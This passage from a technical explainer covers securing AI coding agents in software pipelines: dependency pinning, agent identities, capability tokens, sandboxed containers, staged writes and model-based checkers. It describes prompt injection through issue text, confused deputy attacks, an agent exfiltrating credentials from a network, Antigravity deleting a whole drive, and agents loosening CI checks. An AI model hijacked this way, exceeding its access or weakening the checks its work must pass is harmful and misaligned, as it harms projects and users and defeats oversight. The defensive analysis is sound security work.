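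The boundary between the public registry and the project's dependency list failed. Nobody independent of the agent had examined the bait package and everything it pulled in. ReversingLabs had been detecting malicious versions of the hidden package since October 2025, so a check against its findings could have stopped the commit.

### Pinning, and checking what arrived

Pinning means naming the exact version of a component to use, so that a later release cannot replace it unnoticed. A version tag is a weak pin, as the Trivy attack showed. A hash is stronger because it is computed from the component's content, so different code has a different hash.

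Pinning a component's version may not fix the versions of its dependencies. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a server that Corelight, a security company, ran in its lab to connect coding assistants to other tools. The server's configuration named one fixed release, but it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. The launcher ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Corelight reviewed 35 such servers and found a similar gap in the recommended installation methods for 23 of them.

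Corelight then installed five servers once from lock files and turned off their update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages never changed.

Plugins add features to the agent, and skills are bundles of instructions and scripts that it loads for particular tasks. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin gets all of the user's permissions. A skill may invoke a command that runs a script, which then contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

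Marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this process, which it called Plugin4Shell. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin looked intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the different code could reach existing installations without any user action.

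The vulnerable agents did not check, after downloading a plugin, that the commit on disk matched the pinned commit. This check has to happen inside the agent's own software, so AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that no marketplace can fix the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI patched their agents, Google retired Gemini CLI without a fix, and Microsoft had not patched Copilot when AIR published. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks the misleading names the attack needs, but the researchers noted that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

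AIR proved the flaw with its own working exploits. In separate research, it found 925 skills that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. Control of a trusted repository is therefore a realistic starting point for an attack. However, AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a plugin filter, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

### Approved sources and waiting periods

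A project can allow only what it has approved. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF GitHub Actions Repository* describes such a system for ready-made pipeline steps. Apache blocks steps from outside sources by default, and its infrastructure team reviews each proposed addition for usefulness, upkeep, security and code quality. A similar list of approved packages would stop an agent from installing a package whose name it had invented, even if an attacker had registered that name.

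An approved publisher's next release can still be unsafe. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described one such case in *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories*. Attackers released a poisoned version of Nx Console, a legitimate code editor extension, that the editor's automatic updates could install. One copy compromised a GitHub employee's device and gave the attackers access to internal repositories.

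CISA advised pinning versions, using known sources and waiting at least three hours before pulling a new package. The wait gives other people time to find any malware. It would have avoided the poisoned versions of chalk and debug, two popular JavaScript packages, which were live for about two hours in September 2025. It would have been too short for Cline's unauthorised release, which was live for about eight hours, or the malicious Claude Code extension, which Thoughtworks says was available for about 11 hours.

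A wait of a few days covers all of these. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Some projects wait longer. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Before the default changed, Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a wait, most commonly of seven days.

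GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that waiting before installing a new release does little against a dormant backdoor or a compromised build system. A wait would not have been enough against PromptMink either, since older versions of the hidden package were also malicious. A delay set in Dependabot also doesn't apply to a fixing agent that runs the install command itself. The project has to set the wait in the package manager or at an internal registry, preferably where the agent can't change it. The JavaScript package manager pnpm now waits 24 hours by default, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

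Waiting to install new package versions can break builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes builds that failed because a package several steps down the dependency chain was too new. Delaying a security fix is worse, because the project keeps running code with a known vulnerability. Dependabot exempts security updates from its wait, but a fix not yet identified as a security update is still delayed. Pinned code also goes out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, including some that mattered for security.

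Thoughtworks recommends a fast lane for urgent patches that someone has verified. In the date library, a maintainer should decide which patches use the fast lane, after checking a published security advisory. If the fixing agent could decide, an attacker could get a malicious release through just by describing it as urgent.

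## Agent identities, credentials and permissions

Trigger rules, trust levels and approved packages make it harder to mislead the agent that fixes bugs in the date library. If someone misleads it anyway, the damage depends on what its credentials allow. They often allow far more than fixing a bug requires, because the agent inherited them from a person or machine that needed them for other work.

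### What an agent inherits

Ambient authority is authority that a program has because of where it runs or whose account it runs under, rather than because someone granted it for the task. If a maintainer starts the fixing agent on a laptop, the agent can use everything the maintainer can use from there, such as other repositories, cloud accounts and perhaps the registry key. To correct the arithmetic for 31 January, it needs access to only one repository.

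*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) cites a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran there for two months and sent login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The agent had all of the administrator's rights. An account limited to its task would have prevented it from accessing most of that material.

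Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with secrets in its environment variables. The secrets leaked in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, none leaked in ten more runs, and the agent still finished its task every time. The test used one model on an artificial task, so the 100% leak rate is weak evidence about real pipelines. It does show that a project can remove a secret the task doesn't need with almost no downside.

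A pipeline enlarges an agent's ambient authority. Suppose the fixing agent can only push to a branch and open a pull request. The pipeline then runs the tests on that branch, including some the agent wrote. If the runner holds a token with write access to the main code, the agent's code runs with that access too. Goel calls this privilege amplification, and it also occurs when an agent in a tight sandbox triggers a workflow that runs outside the sandbox with production credentials.

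GitHub therefore treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor. Workflows don't run on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access approves the run, so the agent has to wait to learn whether its tests pass. Administrators can now turn this requirement off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), but GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The date library could avoid most of this trade-off by running the tests automatically on a runner without secrets and requiring approval only for jobs that need them. Before approving, the maintainer should check for changes to workflow files, as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises.

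### Three ways to name the actor

An agent uses an account to send requests to GitHub or a package registry. The service checks the account's rights to decide what to allow, and records the account's name in its logs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) examines 11 published case studies of agents going wrong and classes seven as failures of identity or authorization, in which the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something no authorized person had requested. This classification is one author's reading, but it suggests that a better model would only partly solve the problem.

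The simplest choice is to let the agent use a person's account. This is common, probably because it takes no setup. GitLab's product page *Governed Software Factory* describes the result as a "shadow factory" where nobody can verify who or what made a change. Sharing an account also undermines review, because an agent that runs as a maintainer can approve other people's pull requests in the maintainer's name. And the project can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the maintainer's too.

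*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent missing from a central register. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has its own account, which can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge pull requests. GitHub names Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who requested the work as co-author.

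A separate account does not prevent the confused deputy problem. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own account has permission, although the employee's does not. GitHub reduces this risk by letting only people with write access to the repository start Copilot.

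Composite identity links each request to both the agent and the user it acts for. In GitLab's version, the token belongs to a service account (an account for a program) and also carries the ID number of the user who made the request. GitLab allows an action only if both the account and the user have access. In GitLab's (2025) examples, an agent with access to a project can't open it for a user who lacks access, and a user who can read a confidential issue can't have it read by an agent whose account is barred from it. This check would have blocked the deletion in the firewall logs example.

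The method requires a user. GitLab's customer documentation, *Composite identity*, explains that when a schedule starts the agent, the service account's role is the only limit on what the agent can do. Separate accounts also take work to maintain. GitLab's planning document *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* lists manual creation, the need for maintainer-level rights and poor scaling among the drawbacks of the company's earlier service accounts. GitLab now creates an account automatically when a group enables a new agent workflow.

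No common standard yet settles these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is still collecting comments on a concept paper for its agent identity project, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### The permission rule

Three questions decide what an agent should be able to do: what the user may do, what this agent may ever do, and what the present task needs. If U, A and T are the sets of actions that each answer permits, the agent's effective permission P is their intersection:

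P = U ∩ A ∩ T

An action is refused if it is missing from any of the sets. This rule would have stopped Norm Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file, because the user who named the file had no right to change it.

GitLab applies the first two terms. If a user with the Maintainer role starts an agent whose service account has the lower Developer role, the agent works as a Developer. However, the agent can access every project that both the user and the service account can access, including projects where the user has never used it. An agent that someone started to fix the date library could therefore open an unrelated private project. The third term would prevent this, and GitHub's limit of one branch per task partly implements it.

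For the date library, the rule might give these results:

| Agent and task | User's rights (U) | Agent's policy (A) | Task's scope (T) | Effective permission (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent sorts the report | Those of the maintainer who set up triage: full control of the project | Read issues; label and comment | The new issue | Read, label and comment on that issue |
| Fixing agent corrects the arithmetic | Those of the maintainer who assigned the issue: full control of the project | Read code; push to new branches; open pull requests; never edit workflow files | One branch; source and test folders | Change source and tests on that branch; open one pull request |
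| Release agent publishes version 4.2.1 | Those of the maintainer who approved the release: full control of the project | Read main code; request publication; never edit code | One approved commit; one version number | Request one upload of that version |

The first row requires a compromise on U. The stranger who filed the report can't label issues, so if U held the stranger's rights, the triage agent couldn't label the report either. The project has to run triage on a maintainer's authority, or on no user's authority, as GitLab does with scheduled runs. In both cases U no longer excludes anything that matters, so the limits have to come from the agent's policy and the task's scope.

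The second row has a similar weakness. The maintainer assigned the issue, but the stranger wrote it, and a hidden instruction in it would reach the fixing agent under the maintainer's authority. The rule can't prevent that, but it confines the damage to one unmerged branch. Composite identity is thus most useful when a user with few rights makes a request directly. A narrow task scope matters more when untrusted text reaches an agent through a trusted user.

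In the third row, the agent only requests the upload, and a separate job holds the publishing key, so the key stays out of the agent's container.

### Credentials that expire with the job

Permissions that are correct when a project sets them can later become too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about keys that stay the same for long periods or that several agents share, because anyone who steals one can act as a trusted agent. It also describes an agent that checks its permissions once at start-up and relies on the stored answer, so an attacker can later exploit an outdated decision. Its remedies include checking each action as it happens and, as CyberScoop reports, using short-lived credentials.

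Per-job credentials work roughly as follows. When the release job starts, the pipeline service gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow. The job sends this statement to the package registry, which compares it with the details the maintainers registered in advance. If they match, the registry returns a token that can publish only this package and expires within minutes. The project stores no permanent publishing key, so an attacker cannot steal one between releases.

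GitLab creates a one-time composite identity for each agent run. The agent's token allows only a few kinds of request, and the pipeline job that the run starts gets a different token with its own limits. GitLab also sells a secrets manager that limits credentials to particular jobs, so that one compromised job doesn't expose other jobs' credentials. It replaces shared pipeline variables, which any job can read.

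Expiry would have made Cline's stolen npm token useless. But expiry doesn't help if an attacker controls the release job while it is running, because the registry will issue a new token to the attacker's code. An attacker could gain that control through a shared cache, like Cline's, or an altered scanner, like Trivy.

Exchanging tokens frequently creates more opportunities for mistakes. GitLab's *[18.10] Fix composite identity support for dependency proxy access* describes a service that exchanged an agent's composite token for a short-lived one. The new token carried only one ID number, so the link between the agent and the user was lost. The service refused access, which was inconvenient but safe. If it had accepted the remaining identity as sufficient, it would have skipped one of the two checks without anyone noticing.

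### Tokens that can only lose rights

A fixing agent may start sub-agents, such as one to search the code and one to write a test. If they run in the fixing agent's environment, they inherit its ambient authority, and the permission rule no longer describes what they can do. A capability token addresses this problem. It is a credential that specifies which actions its holder can take on which objects, and the holder can pass on a weaker copy but never a stronger one.

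Hegelich and colleagues use such tokens in ActiveSecHarness, a proposed harness in which a fixed security kernel checks every tool call and no agent can rewrite the kernel. A token's scope covers the tools, folders, programs and network addresses that the agent can use, how long it can use them and how many calls it can make. For a parent agent and its sub-agent, the kernel requires:

Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent)

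The tokens follow a 2014 design called macaroons and rely on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code. The chain is built in this way:

1. The kernel holds a root key K. It writes the first set of limits, L₁, and computes s₁ = HMAC(K, L₁). The fixing agent receives L₁ and s₁.
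2. To create a weaker token, the fixing agent adds further limits, L₂, and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, L₂), using the first code as the key. The sub-agent receives L₁, L₂ and s₂, but not s₁.
3. When the sub-agent makes a call, the kernel recomputes the chain from K. It accepts the token only if the final code matches, and then checks the call against both sets of limits.

The sub-agent can add an L₃ the same way. It can't remove L₂, because that would require s₁, which it never received and can't derive from s₂.

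In the date library, the fixing agent might be allowed for 30 minutes to edit the source and test folders, run the tests and contact one package registry. It could give its test-writing helper a ten-minute token for the test folder only, with no network access. If the code contained a malicious instruction from a web page to send files elsewhere, the helper might try to obey, but the kernel would refuse the connection. The helper could still ask the fixing agent to make the connection, which would create another confused deputy problem, this time between two agents.

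The tokens also don't prevent two agents from combining their rights. One agent could read a secret and write it to a shared file, and another with network access could send the file out, without either exceeding its scope. ActiveSecHarness therefore keeps a ledger that marks files containing sensitive material and passes the mark to any agent that reads them. A marked agent can't use the network until someone authorized clears it.

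Hegelich and colleagues tested this on 12 attacks and 12 ordinary coding workflows, each with five steps. A policy that judged each step separately missed four attacks. A simpler rule that stopped an agent from making changes after it had read any untrusted text caught all 12 attacks but also blocked ten ordinary workflows. The ledger and the kernel's other checks caught every attack and blocked no ordinary workflows. The designers wrote the test cases themselves. They also did not test the token chain separately, so the results support the ledger more than the tokens.

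### Keeping author, approver and publisher apart

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no actor can complete it alone. In a software pipeline, the author of a change must not approve it, edit the checks it must pass, or publish it. An attacker who takes over the agent that writes fixes then needs at least one other safeguard to fail before the change reaches users.

The first difficulty with agents is deciding who the author of a change is. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it has in effect approved their own work. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request, so if the repository requires approvals, somebody else must give one. *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's own developers, explains that GitLab gets the same result by always recording the human as the author of a merge request, even when the agent's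 account opened it. If the agent were the author, GitLab's rule against approving one's own merge request would not apply to the person behind it. These restrictions are a problem for small projects. If the date library had only one maintainer, nobody could approve the fixes that the maintainer requested.

GitHub and GitLab differ in how they attribute changes made by agents that start without a request. GitHub attributes the agent's pull requests to whoever created the automation and bars that person from approving them. GitLab lists the service account as both author and committer, so attribution alone doesn't prevent anyone from approving the changes, including the person who configured the agent. GitLab also cautions against letting several agents share a service account, because the account may then appear to have both written and reviewed a change.

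The ban on editing the checks is harder to keep because maintaining the pipeline is useful work for an agent. In the factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied, two language models rated the effects of the agents' changes to the CI workflows and identified seven that loosened checks. In one type of change, agents sped up the pipeline by moving slow end-to-end tests to a nightly run, so some faults were found only after the merge. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign that the agents were trying to cheat, but an agent whose goal is a faster pipeline has a reason to weaken the checks even without an attack.

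The date library could let a maintenance agent propose changes to workflow files while barring the fixing agent from them, as in the table above. A good fix usually comes with a new test, so the project could let the fixing agent add tests but require a maintainer's separate approval whenever it changes or removes an existing one.

The same principle applies to the permissions themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that no agent be able to change its own privileges. Otherwise, the fixing agent could obey every limit in the table and still expand its access by changing those limits. The Directorate also recommends that agents delegate work without prior approval only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

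### Errors in the code that grants permission

All of these rules depend on software that applies them correctly. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) examined five files from the open agent frameworks OpenCode, Hermes, Goose and OpenHuman. Three of the files contain permission code: a table of command patterns, a component that asks users to approve dangerous commands, and a classifier that uses a language model to decide whether a tool only reads data. The other two are an instruction document and a module that scores how fresh an agent's memories are.

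Kwon had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, review the files with a structured procedure, and it reported 49 defects. Kwon sorts them into four classes: boundaries that don't match the intended policy (11), failures that the calling program can't detect (14), conditions that the code assumes but never checks (12), and checks that can never take effect (4). These counts add up to 41, although Kwon states that all 49 defects fit the classes. In one example, the user gave a permission for a single session, but the code recorded it as permanent. Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, found nothing in the four code files.

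The defects were less serious than they first appeared. The model had put three of the 49 in the top grade, which covers defects that are exploitable or that let actions through when a check fails. Kwon then pooled the findings with those from a simpler review, removed the original grades and had them graded again. Of about 75 findings, the new graders put none in the top grade and judged 21 to be real defects that did not block normal operation, 46 minor and 8 false. Models from two other companies also put none in the top grade. The study is evidence that permission code contains ordinary mistakes that scanners miss, but it gives no reason to think these five files could be exploited.

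*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites several user bug reports in which permission rules failed. In one, the harness compared only the beginning of a command line with its list of approved commands, so further commands on the same line were not checked. In others, the rules were too strict. A saved approval did not match a slightly different form of the command, and a setting that should have turned off the prompts had no effect. Users who see the same prompt dozens of times have a reason to grant broader permissions than they intended.

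The most damaging reported incidents involve Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A user asked it to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive. According to one report, such a deletion happened because the tool misread a file path and an automatic-run setting let the command run without approval. If the operating system had restricted the agent to the project folder, the same error would have deleted one project at most.

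A list of permitted tools can also give a false sense of safety. When Jiang and Lysenko set up their factory's agents, they found that tool lists alone did not enforce the permissions they wanted on GitHub. This is probably because the list controls which tools the harness offers, while GitHub checks only the token. An agent with a command shell and a token with broad permissions can reach GitHub without the listed tools.

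Tool lists do help when they remove a capability. In another of Goel's tests, an agent that needed only to read and write files used the command shell in 40% of runs. Removing the shell from the list ended this, but the task completion rate fell from 70% to 60%.

Jiang and Lysenko responded by having their set-up procedure test each restriction before any agent starts work. The date library's maintainers could do the same in a copy of the repository, using the fixing agent's actual token. They would try to push to the main branch, change a workflow file and publish a package, and would start the agent only after GitHub and the registry had rejected all three attempts.

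## Isolating agents and staging their writes

Testing the fixing agent's token shows which requests GitHub and the package registry will refuse, but not what the agent can do on the runner. There it can read files, start programs and open network connections without permission from either service, so the runner itself has to restrict these actions. GitHub Agentic Workflows sets such limits and also stops the agent from changing the repository directly. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview on 11 June and has revised its rules many times since.

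### From a text file to a running agent

The date library's maintainers would describe the fixing agent's job in a Markdown file. The body holds instructions in English, and a header lists the permissions, tools and network addresses. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. According to GitHub, the compiler rejects settings it doesn't recognise and expressions that would insert a secret. It also replaces the version tag of each ready-made step with an exact commit, which would have protected a project that compiled its workflow before the attack on Trivy. In strict mode, the default, it also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of network addresses.

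The compiled file fixes the jobs, their order and their permissions before the agent starts. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also requires the compiler to record a hash of the settings and the workflow to check it before running. If someone raised a limit only in the compiled file, the check would fail. Someone who can change the source file could recompile it and record a new hash, so the project still has to review changes to both files.

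After checking the trigger and cleaning the issue text, GitHub starts the agent in its own container with a read-only token for the repository. Three trusted containers control the agent's connections.

The firewall is the only way out of the agent's private network. Rules in the operating system redirect web traffic to a proxy server, which checks each destination against the workflow's list of permitted domains. The date library's list might include little besides the package registry. Before it starts the agent, the set-up program gives up its right to change the redirection rules, so the agent doesn't inherit that right. The list stops the agent from contacting an attacker's server, but the agent could still send data out through any permitted site that accepts uploads.

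The model proxy holds the key for the model service. An agent has to contact its model before every step, so it would normally need this key. In GitHub's design, the agent instead sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package can't steal the key and use it elsewhere. However, GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so the package can still send its own requests through the proxy while the container is running.

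The tool gateway holds the credentials for connected tools. It starts each MCP server in a separate container and passes the agent's requests to it. GitHub lets maintainers list the operations that each server may offer, such as reading issues and searching code. If an attacker takes over one server, the separate containers prevent the attacker from reading the memory of the agent or the other servers.

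### A bare container or one that can build software

The safest container would hold only the agent, but to fix the month-end bug, the agent has to run the library's tests, which need a programming language, packages and perhaps a compiler. GitHub decided against installing these in the container because that would repeat set-up work that Actions already does on the runner, and the firewall would have to permit more addresses for the downloads.

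GitHub lets the agent see the runner's files. In the version its engineers described in March, the container mounts the runner's whole file system as read-only and covers selected paths with empty temporary folders. A chroot, a Unix mechanism that changes which folder a program treats as the top of the file system, then confines the agent to this view. The agent can run the installed copy of Python but can't alter it.

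GitHub's documentation describes a somewhat different arrangement, in which the agent has read-only access to some system folders, can write to the runner's home and temporary folders, and receives some environment variables. GitHub calls this mode more permissive than a plain container. Many command-line tools save their credentials in the home folder, so maintainers should make sure no earlier step in the same job logs in to anything.

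A project can make this choice separately for each agent. The triage agent only reads issues and proposes labels, so a bare container is enough. The fixing agent needs the permissive mode so that it can run its fixes before submitting them.

### Declaring a change instead of making it

An agent with a read-only token can't open a pull request itself, but it can ask for one through a mechanism that GitHub calls safe outputs. The agent calls a tool named for the action it wants, such as creating a pull request, and supplies a title and description. The tool checks the format and adds the request as a line in a file. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file, and a separate job downloads it, checks the requests and carries out those that pass. Only this later job holds a token with write access. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't steal that token, because the job that uses it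 hasn't started.

The maintainers choose which kinds of change the agent may request and how many of each. GitHub's March post used a limit of three pull requests per run as an example. The October specification sets a default of one, which GitHub opens as a draft, and the maintainers can raise the limit. If they set it to three and the fixing agent requests four, the job rejects all four. GitHub's reason is that carrying out only some of the requests could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. The rule also means that an agent stuck in a loop produces an error message instead of three pointless pull requests.

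For each request, the later job goes through these steps in order:

1. It checks that the request has the right format for its kind.
2. It counts the requests of each kind and compares the totals with the limits.
3. It cleans the text, for example by removing hidden characters and disabling mentions of people the project hasn't approved.
4. If the project has a list of permitted domains, it removes links to any others.
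5. If the request concerns another repository, it checks that the project has approved that repository.
6. It replaces placeholders with real issue numbers, since an agent may refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet.
7. It sends the request to GitHub.

A request must pass the first six steps to reach the last. The tool the agent calls also applies some of the limits during the run, so the agent can shorten an overlong comment and try again. The later job repeats these checks in case someone has tampered with the file.

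Other rules limit where a change can go. By default, a comment or label from the triage agent goes to the issue that started the run, even if the agent supplies a different issue number. This applies the permission rule's task limit. For pull requests, the job checks the changed files against a list of protected files and, separately, a list of allowed ones. The date library's maintainers could use these lists to keep the fixing agent from changing the project's workflow files.

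The limits apply to each run separately. If ten strangers each file an issue and each issue starts a run, the project can receive ten pull requests even with a limit of one per run. Preventing that requires a control that counts pull requests across runs.

GitHub published 21 revisions of the specification between the preview's release and 1 October, and still labels it a working draft. Several revisions closed gaps where trusted code handles data that the agent controls. In August, GitHub required the later job to discard any field that the request format doesn't define. On 12 September, it extended the rule about targets to labels. On 23 September, it added a threat in which the agent places a false repository configuration in its working folder, causing a trusted program to work in the wrong place. The program must now consult a folder list that the compiler made before the agent started.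 Cline's release job had a similar weakness because it loaded files that the triage job could affect.

Staging doesn't check whether a fix is correct. A pull request that handles 31 January correctly but breaks leap years would pass all of these steps, because it has the right format, number and destination. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

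### What still holds when a layer fails

GitHub groups these controls into three layers. Each one limits the damage from a failure in the layers above it, but can't make up for a failure below. In the date library, failures might look like this:

| Layer that fails | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: the stages and the checks between them | The maintainers allow unlimited pull requests | The agent has no write token, and the firewall limits its connections |
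| Configuration: which part receives which token and connection | The maintainers put the publishing key in the agent's container | The containers stay separate, so the agent can't read the model key or the tool credentials |
| Substrate: the virtual machine, the containers and the three trusted programs | An attacker exploits a flaw in the container software | No protection that relies on separation inside that machine |

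In the configuration example, a strict limit on pull requests isn't enough, because a hijacked agent with the publishing key could upload a package straight to the registry if the firewall permits that address. GitHub states that the planning layer doesn't protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

A substrate failure is the most serious, but the damage it can do depends on where the jobs run. GitHub's hosted runners give each job a new virtual machine, so an attacker who broke out of the agent's container could take the model key and tool credentials but would find no write token there. A project that runs all its jobs on its own single server doesn't have this protection.

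### Fixed rules and a second model

Most of GitHub's checks follow fixed rules, which produce the same result for the same request however persuasive its wording. But the rules cover only the cases someone anticipated. A language model can make broader checks, such as whether a patch matches the issue it is supposed to fix, but it can also be wrong.

GitHub uses a model for one check, which runs between the agent's job and the job that writes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the workflow's instructions, the requested changes and the patch, and checks them for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it reports any of these, or if the check itself breaks down, the workflow fails and nothing reaches the repository.

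By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent. The two may miss the same problems, and text that misled the agent could also mislead the checker if the agent copied it into the patch. Projects can choose another engine, add conventional scanners, or turn the model off and rely on the scanners. For the date library, it would be sensible to add a secret scanner because it doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

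Projects can also set the check to warn instead of block. Under the specification, a new pull request or comment then goes ahead with a prominent caution. A push to an existing pull request becomes a new pull request, also with a caution, while labels, closures and merges don't happen. Warning works for code because a maintainer sees the caution before merging, but it's less suitable for leaks, since a secret in a public comment is exposed as soon as the comment appears. A public project like the date library should therefore keep the blocking mode.

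Hegelich and colleagues directly compared fixed rules with a model, using the security kernel from ActiveSecHarness. They wrote 252 test cases: 120 attacks, 120 ordinary coding actions and 12 single steps taken from longer attacks. Each case describes one tool call, which the checker must allow or refuse. The table gives the results for five ways of deciding. The kernel has two rows because they tested it before and after adding rules.

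| Who decides | Attacks blocked, of 132 | Ordinary actions refused, of 120 | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every call goes ahead | 0 | 0 | Under 0.001 ms |
| A list of forbidden text patterns | 58 (43.9%) | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| A small language model | 132 (100%) | 118 (98.3%) | 142 ms |
| The kernel, as first tested | 124 (93.9%) | 0 | 0.03 ms |
| The kernel, with five added rules | 132 (100%) | 0 | 0.03 ms |
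| The kernel, with advice from the model | 132 (100%) | 0 | 142 ms |

The most useful figure for the kernel is its initial block rate of 93.9%. Hegelich and colleagues added the five rules after seeing which attacks had got through, so the later 100% shows only that the new rules work on the attacks that prompted them. Of the eight attacks that the kernel initially missed, three could not have done harm because the harness doesn't pass commands to a shell. The other five exposed real gaps, and included a program disguised as source code and a cloud key in an unexpected format. Even 93.9% is probably higher than a project should expect, since the same people designed the kernel and wrote the attacks.

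The absence of false refusals in 120 cases is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval extends up to 3%. At a 3% rate, an agent that makes several hundred tool calls in a session would repeatedly have legitimate calls refused.

The model, Qwen3 4B, blocked every attack by refusing almost everything, including routine test runs. It was a weak comparison, though, because it has only four billion parameters, runs on an ordinary computer, and was given a short prompt that asked only for a verdict. Hegelich and colleagues expect that a leading model would refuse far fewer ordinary actions but take longer to decide. The results are a good reason not to let a small model approve each action, but they don't show how well a large one would do.

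Another 142 milliseconds would hardly matter to a coding agent that often waits seconds for its own model to choose the next step, so the delay is a weaker objection than the paper suggests. The clearer problem with the combined arrangement is that every call waited for advice that never changed the kernel's decision. Hegelich and colleagues would use models to review code and write security tests, outside the individual tool calls. GitHub's design is close to this, since its model examines a run's output once and the fixed rules apply regardless of the result.

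### Labels that travel with data

Some attacks consist entirely of permitted steps, such as when one agent writes a secret to a shared file and another sends the file out. A check on the last step alone would find an ordinary file and an approved address. The ledger in ActiveSecHarness, described earlier, catches such attacks by marking the file and any agent that reads it.

The mark is part of a label with two ratings, which every file and every agent session carries. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) through 1 (sanitised) and 2 (derived) to 3 (untrusted). Sensitivity is 0 for public and 1 for sensitive. When an agent reads a file, or writes to one, the receiving side takes the higher number on each scale:

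(t₁, s₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂))

Suppose the fixing agent reads a settings file that contains a test password, then writes a note about the settings to a shared folder. Reading the password gives the agent the label (0, 1), and the note gets the same label. A documentation agent has already read a summary of an issue and has the label (2, 0). When it reads the note, its label becomes (2, 1), and the kernel blocks it from posting the note to an approved website. The kernel can do this without detecting suspicious behaviour by either agent or finding the password in the text.

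The label determines what an agent may do next:

| Data the agent has read | What the kernel allows |
|---|---|
| Untrusted and public, such as a stranger's issue | Inspecting local files |
| Derived and public, such as a summary of that issue | Editing the project, unpacking archives, running tests without a network |
| Sensitive, at any level of trust | No arbitrary commands and no network |

ActiveSecHarness rates trust and sensitivity separately, which prevents the common mistake of assuming that cleaning a file also makes it less sensitive. Removing hidden characters makes a file's text safer to read, but any password in the file is still secret, so cleaning improves only the trust rating. Lowering the sensitivity rating requires removing the secret or getting permission from a person.

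Under these rules, once the date library's fixing agent has read the report about 31 January, it can edit code and run tests but can't download a package. The maintainers would have to install the packages beforehand or approve an exception. The summary is also a weak point, because it lets the agent edit files instead of only inspecting them, yet a model may write it, and an instruction hidden in the issue could survive. The agent might then write a harmful fix, though it still couldn't send data out.

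The evidence for labels comes from the five-step attacks described earlier. Four of them got past the step-by-step policy, but only two of those clearly depended on where data had come from. In one, an untrusted issue led the agent to run a permitted shell program, and in the other, one agent passed a secret to another through a file. The remaining two hid harmful content inside an archive or a file, which a good content check could find without labels. Only the label system had such checks, so the comparison overstates what the labels contributed. Updating the labels took about 0.024 milliseconds per step in sequences of up to 50 steps, so speed isn't an obstacle.

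GitHub's specification uses a simpler kind of label for the notes that agents keep between runs, storing them by the trust levels of its integrity filter. A run can read notes from its own level and higher ones, but not lower ones. If the triage agent works at the lowest level and records a stranger's claim that the month-end tests are unreliable, a fixing agent at the "approved" level won't see the note.

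GitHub's treatment of secrecy is coarser. Since 29 September the specification has listed the exposure of private data as a separate threat. If a workflow can read private data, the gateway must by default restrict what goes to public destinations, and projects can't turn this off in strict mode. The boundary has failed in practice. Levi reported in *GitLost* that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories through an issue in a public one.

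### Distributing controls through the harness

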